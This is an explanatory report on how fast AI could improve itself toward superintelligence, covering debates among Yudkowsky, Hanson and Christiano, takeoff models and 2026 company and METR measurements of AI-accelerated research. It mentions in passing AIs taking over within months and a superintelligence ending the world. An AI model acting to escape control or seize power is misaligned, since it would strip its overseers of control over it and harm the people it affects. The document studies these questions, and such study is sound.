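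A superintelligence could find a great deal in the scientific literature, perhaps within days. But Swanson's idea still needed a trial, and laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring the proteins. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments. If a problem requires ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, the work takes five years. A better planner might need only three, which would take 18 months, but could not finish in less than six months if even one was necessary.

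Kelly also applies his argument to intelligence itself, saying that inventing a better mind takes experiments as well as thought. That is true, but an experiment on an AI model is a computation, and better software can make it faster and reduce the computing power it needs. As an objection to rapid progress in AI research, thinkism therefore reduces to the dispute about computing power. It is a much stronger objection to rapid progress in medicine, because nothing comparable speeds up a cell.

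### The Goodhart argument

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects this to happen to an AI that improves itself inside a data centre. Its test scores would soar, but the gains would not carry over to the world outside. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system gets good at most things only by practising them.
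2. Practice requires real problems and some way to tell whether an attempt worked.
3. For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but no step-by-step record of people doing it.
4. A more efficient learner cannot learn from records that do not exist.
5. Simulations cannot fill the gap, because the AI cannot judge success at a task it does not yet understand. Often the right answer also depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, which nobody knows until they do it.
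6. The practice therefore has to come from using the AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Programming is the main exception, since a program's text is the work itself. Reed compares training on most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even in programming, scores can be misleading. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

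Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so software could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities lagged behind.

Many people expect automated researchers to solve this problem too. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens by arguing that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would then remove every remaining obstacle, including robotics. That mostly restates what Reed denies. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a better reply. Optimists expect the automated researchers to first develop a learning method as efficient as a human's, using mostly artificial data. The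 AI would then need only a little real experience in each new field, just as a new employee doesn't need a million examples to learn a job.

Reed answers that nobody can tell which learning method is best without trying them on varied real problems. But a company could create such tests by removing a language or a branch of chemistry from the training data, then seeing how quickly each method learned it from the material held back. Self-play experiments by Cowsik and colleagues also suggest that some learning ability transfers, since practice on abstract programs improved predictions of English and DNA.

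Held-back records test how well a system learns from documents, not how well it learns by acting. Reed is therefore probably right that some contact with the world is unavoidable, but he does not show that it has to take long. If a task gives feedback within an hour, 10,000 copies of an AI could collect 10,000 hours of practice in that hour and share what they learned. But if the task is running a company, and the results of a decision take a year to appear, extra copies cannot make them appear sooner.

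### What a system can check for itself

The arguments about experiments, thinkism and practice all depend on whether a system can check an improvement without contact with the outside world. The times below are rough estimates.

| Improvement | How to check it | Where | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Run both versions and compare them | Inside | Seconds to hours |
| A mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Inside | Seconds to days |
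| A program that must pass fixed tests | Run the tests | Inside | Seconds to hours |
| A new training method | Train a model and test it | Inside | Days for a small model, months for a large one |
| A robot's skill | Try it on a robot | Outside | Minutes to days |
| A new drug | Test it on cells, animals and patients | Outside | Weeks to years |
| Judging people | Compare predictions with what people do | Outside | Minutes to years |

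Even a sealed system could progress extremely fast on the first three rows, although without a clock it would have to measure the speed of its code by counting instructions instead of seconds.

However, the improvements that are easiest to check may soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which can only double. Speeding up one part of training can save at most the time that part takes, as AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini illustrated. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI starts improving the other parts. New architectures may offer larger gains, but they are expensive to test, so the pace would then depend on training runs and computing power. A takeoff in the abilities that a machine can check internally could plausibly take months if small experiments are informative,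 and years if they are not.

For the abilities in the last three rows, the minimum time is the number of tests that must be run in sequence multiplied by the length of each. This limit is a smaller obstacle to becoming a superintelligence than it seems, even for a system with few senses. The definition compares the system with the best humans, who have to wait for the same experiments, so it could be a better biologist than any of them without curing cancer.

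A text-only system could test its judgement in biology without a laboratory, by predicting the results of past experiments that its builders had kept out of its training. It could work through thousands of these in a day, until it ran out. Controlling robots and judging people are harder to practise this way. Few written records describe the forces on a robot's hand, and a transcript shows what people said but rarely what they did afterwards. Such a system might therefore far exceed humans in mathematics, programming and AI research for some time before it was a superintelligence in the full sense.

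To catch up, the system would need new tests, and having its own instruments would let it finish them sooner. Suppose it must carry out 60 tests one after another, and each takes two days, plus three more for a person to notice the result and type it in. The series would take 300 days, or 120 if the system could read the results directly. Thinking 100 times faster would change neither figure much, but a camera that takes two weeks to buy and set up could save almost six months.

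## Estimates of the time to superintelligence and the measurements so far

Forecasters have tried to combine all these delays into a single figure, but their figures often measure different things. Some give a calendar date, which depends on when a takeoff starts as well as how long it lasts. Others give the time between two milestones, but they may not choose the same two. For example, "one year to superintelligence" might start from an AI that programs better than any human, or from one that has taken over all AI research, and nobody knows how much time would separate those two.

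### Whether one project could pull ahead

In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would "go critical" between 2005 and 2020, meaning that its improvements to itself would keep leading to further ones. No AI had done so by the end of 2020, but the missed date is not evidence about how fast a takeoff would be once it began.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind within days or weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Hanson expected growth to speed up. He suggested that same year that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month. But he expected many firms to share in that growth.

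Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community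 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters most is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. The two largely agreed that a leader can also get far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and that rivals can catch up if information leaks.

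So far rivals have caught up. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that four recent Gemini models have helped restore Google's standing against its competitors. This fits Hanson's view but is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because companies keep stronger models to themselves and none of those models yet does AI research on its own.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

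In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a "slow" takeoff. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined this as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would transform the economy faster than anything in history.

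Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will precede any extremely intelligent one and will already have enormous effects. In a 2021 exchange with him, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that their effects would be proportionate. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but produced very little power at that point. He also argued that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain design that humans have, but nothing like 10% of the impact.

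Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, but engineers do aim for it, so the usefulness of AI should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities. He also thought regulation would keep early AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly ended the world.

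Each has been partly right so far. AI has taken over research in stages, with many useful systems along the way, as Christiano expected. But world output is not close to doubling in four years, so the stages are much clearer in what AI can do than in economic statistics. Christiano's test can't measure a takeoff that happens mostly inside a few companies.

Even a gradual takeoff can eventually become fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was coming very soon. Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

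### Models of a fast takeoff

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a numerical model of takeoff. The forecasters guessed how long each step to superintelligence would take if humans did all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. They then divided each time by how much they expected AI to speed up the research. The last column below assumes that the speed-up rises smoothly during each step.

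| Step | Years at human pace | Speed-up from AI | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one far beyond any human | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 3½ months |
| That researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The steps add up to about ten months, close to the project's central estimate of a year. The model makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but nobody has measured the 95 years or the 250-fold speed-up. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the takeoff would last more than four years.

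Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts later, when AI has fully automated AI research, and estimates how many years of progress at recent rates would happen in the following year. They drew the returns to research from between 0.4 and 3.6 and assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in that year at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%.

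The initial speed-up explains much of the difference between those two chances. If progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, three years' worth of progress would take four and a half months. Ten years' worth would take 15 months, so fitting it into one year requires a faster start or further acceleration. In many of the simulations, diminishing returns or the limits of software prevent that.

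Three or even ten years of progress may not be enough to reach superintelligence. Neither figure can be compared with the 118 years in the *AI 2027* table, because recent progress has relied on more computers and researchers every year.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to build safe AI, expects a much sharper takeoff. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* argues that superintelligence will come from AI with a learning algorithm like the brain's, not from language models. The same brain that evolved among hunter-gatherers can learn quantum physics or run a company, so he thinks its core algorithm must be general and fairly simple. He guesses that once a version of this AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. If 100 people could divide 30 person-years of work perfectly, they would finish in under four months.

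Hanson's point about thousands of small insights counts against this, since early versions of most technologies needed much more work. Byrnes also expected too little of language models if he thought famous conjectures were out of their reach. But he could still be right about a new algorithm. We can't test that by measuring today's systems, because nobody has built the system he describes.

### Sceptics

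Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. In January 2026 the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that many people had pushed back their forecasts as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He also expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

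Inertia in institutions such as hospitals and courts is a good reason to expect slow economic change. It is a much weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company, and therefore a slow takeoff, because the company can adopt a new tool the day it is ready.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is now out of date. In June 2025, researchers at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and Marcus suggested that this might be a knockout blow to language models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is a far longer chain of reasoning, and a computer has checked every step.

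Another much-cited result came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2025 it timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks and found that they took 19% longer with AI tools. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so surveys about AI's effect on productivity can be wrong. The tools have improved too much since then for the 19% figure to describe present work.

The AI Futures Project had moved towards the sceptics for a time. Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model put an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because it represented shortages of power and chips in more detail. Those dates are 38 months apart, over three times the length of takeoff in *AI 2027*, though subtracting one typical date from another only approximates the typical length of takeoff. By April 2026 the project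 was moving back. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought his median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures

AI companies have recently begun to publish measurements of how much research their systems do. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

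Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the average can change without any change in the agents. If 20% of the tasks are monitoring and 80% are writing serving code, the average at the October success rates is 36%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and hand over equal numbers of each, the average rises to 52%. The average can also understate improvement, because people may give better agents harder tasks.

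Researchers also use the agents far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by September the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, while in June they did less than the humans. It lists computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible limits on further gains. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had also grown.

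People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

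The most relevant figure for takeoff speed, though it has received less attention, is the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the index since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Agent use per researcher meanwhile grew 11-fold in a few months. The index may not yet show the full effect of this growth, because most of it came too late to have much influence on a rate averaged over more than a year.

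Google DeepMind published a similar comparison in October 2026. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, and Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its research. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that people handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

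In November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster development of Gemini to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows gap with rivals*, which summarises an interview with the *Financial Times*. His account is compatible with the October report, because a result that is not significant does not rule out a real effect, and Google released more models between October and the interview. But the October report is better evidence of the size of the effect because, unlike the summary of the interview, it gives numbers.

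### Anthropic's figures and METR's investigation

Anthropic grades its research work on Epoch AI's six-level automation scale. At the fifth level, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached the top level, where AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person.

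Such a rapid rise in the share may exaggerate the change in Claude's ability. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks, a small improvement would be enough for it to count as leading all of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that the companies have no standard method and that AI systems help judge work that AI produced.

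METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most direct measurement of speed so far. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that the overall pace was about twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

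METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought that AI's help with research now explained most of the change, but that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The companies' recent rates can be set side by side, although each uses a different index and compares different periods.

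| Company | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 points a year (Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024) | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month before April 2026 | 0.118 points a month since then | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Rate before October 2025 | Rate since October 2025 | 1.9 |

Anthropic may really have accelerated more than the others, but METR also had unusual access to Anthropic's unreleased models. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*, Chan and Huamani give two reasons METR's estimate could be too high. The gains may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, with slower progress on messy ones. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look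 faster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removal. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

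### From individual productivity to research speed

Employees report much larger gains than the index shows. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Exaggeration may explain some of the gap. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In a separate METR (2026) survey that month, people reported working three times as fast with AI but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave some of the lowest estimates.

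Even accurate reports would not mean that research was 12 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with its central values of 0.5 for labour's share and 0.6 for crowding, 12 times the labour on the same computing power makes research 12^(0.5 × 0.6) = 12^0.3 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate, but it doesn't test the model, because other exponents combined with a smaller productivity gain would fit equally well.

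Counting code leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not have risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

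Task success also translates only indirectly into research speed. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The work would take 54% as long, so research would be at most 1.9 times as fast. The limit would be 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The same rise in task success therefore speeds up research much more when success is already high, and a company could report steady gains for years before its research sped up sharply. OpenAI's 46% cannot be used directly in this calculation, because it covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to delegate, and people still have to check the results.

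### Forecasts after the METR report

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses METR's findings to estimate dates. If AI accounted for about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

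They define a superhuman AI researcher by a choice. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in choosing good research ideas in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
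| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep the cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same METR report or other data from Anthropic. Some dates could be too late because the methods behind them leave out further acceleration from automation. The date based on employees' reports could be too early if the employees overstate their gains. The full model gives later dates if it has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

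All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Evidence from one report moved his forecast by about three years, and a different report could move it back just as far.

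Some of the main estimates are set out here with their starting and end points.

| Estimate | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Full automation of AI research | More than 3 years of ordinary progress | About a 60% chance within 1 year |
| Byrnes (2025) | First impressive results from a new kind of AI | Superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years of research |
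| AI Futures Project model (December 2025) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 3 years |
| Lifland and colleagues (2026) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably within 14 months |

Only the last row is a forecast from the present, and it doesn't extend to superintelligence. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived on that schedule, the takeoff that followed could take three months or ten years.

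### Measuring acceleration

If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, ten years of progress would take five. A takeoff requires the pace to keep rising, which only a series of measurements can establish. Suppose the speed-up from AI really was 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If it rises by the same amount every six months, it will be 2.7 times by November 2027. If instead the part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months, as it did in going from 0.2 to 0.7, the speed-up will be 9.6 times by then. Both projections fit the two existing measurements exactly, so those measurements can't show which is right.

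Generation times would help to tell such curves apart. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These runs may have overlapped, so the month or two between their finish dates may not be the generation time. A model that finishes training in September cannot have helped to design one whose training began in August. Outsiders cannot calculate the generation time because neither the start date of each run nor the earlier model that did the research for it is public.
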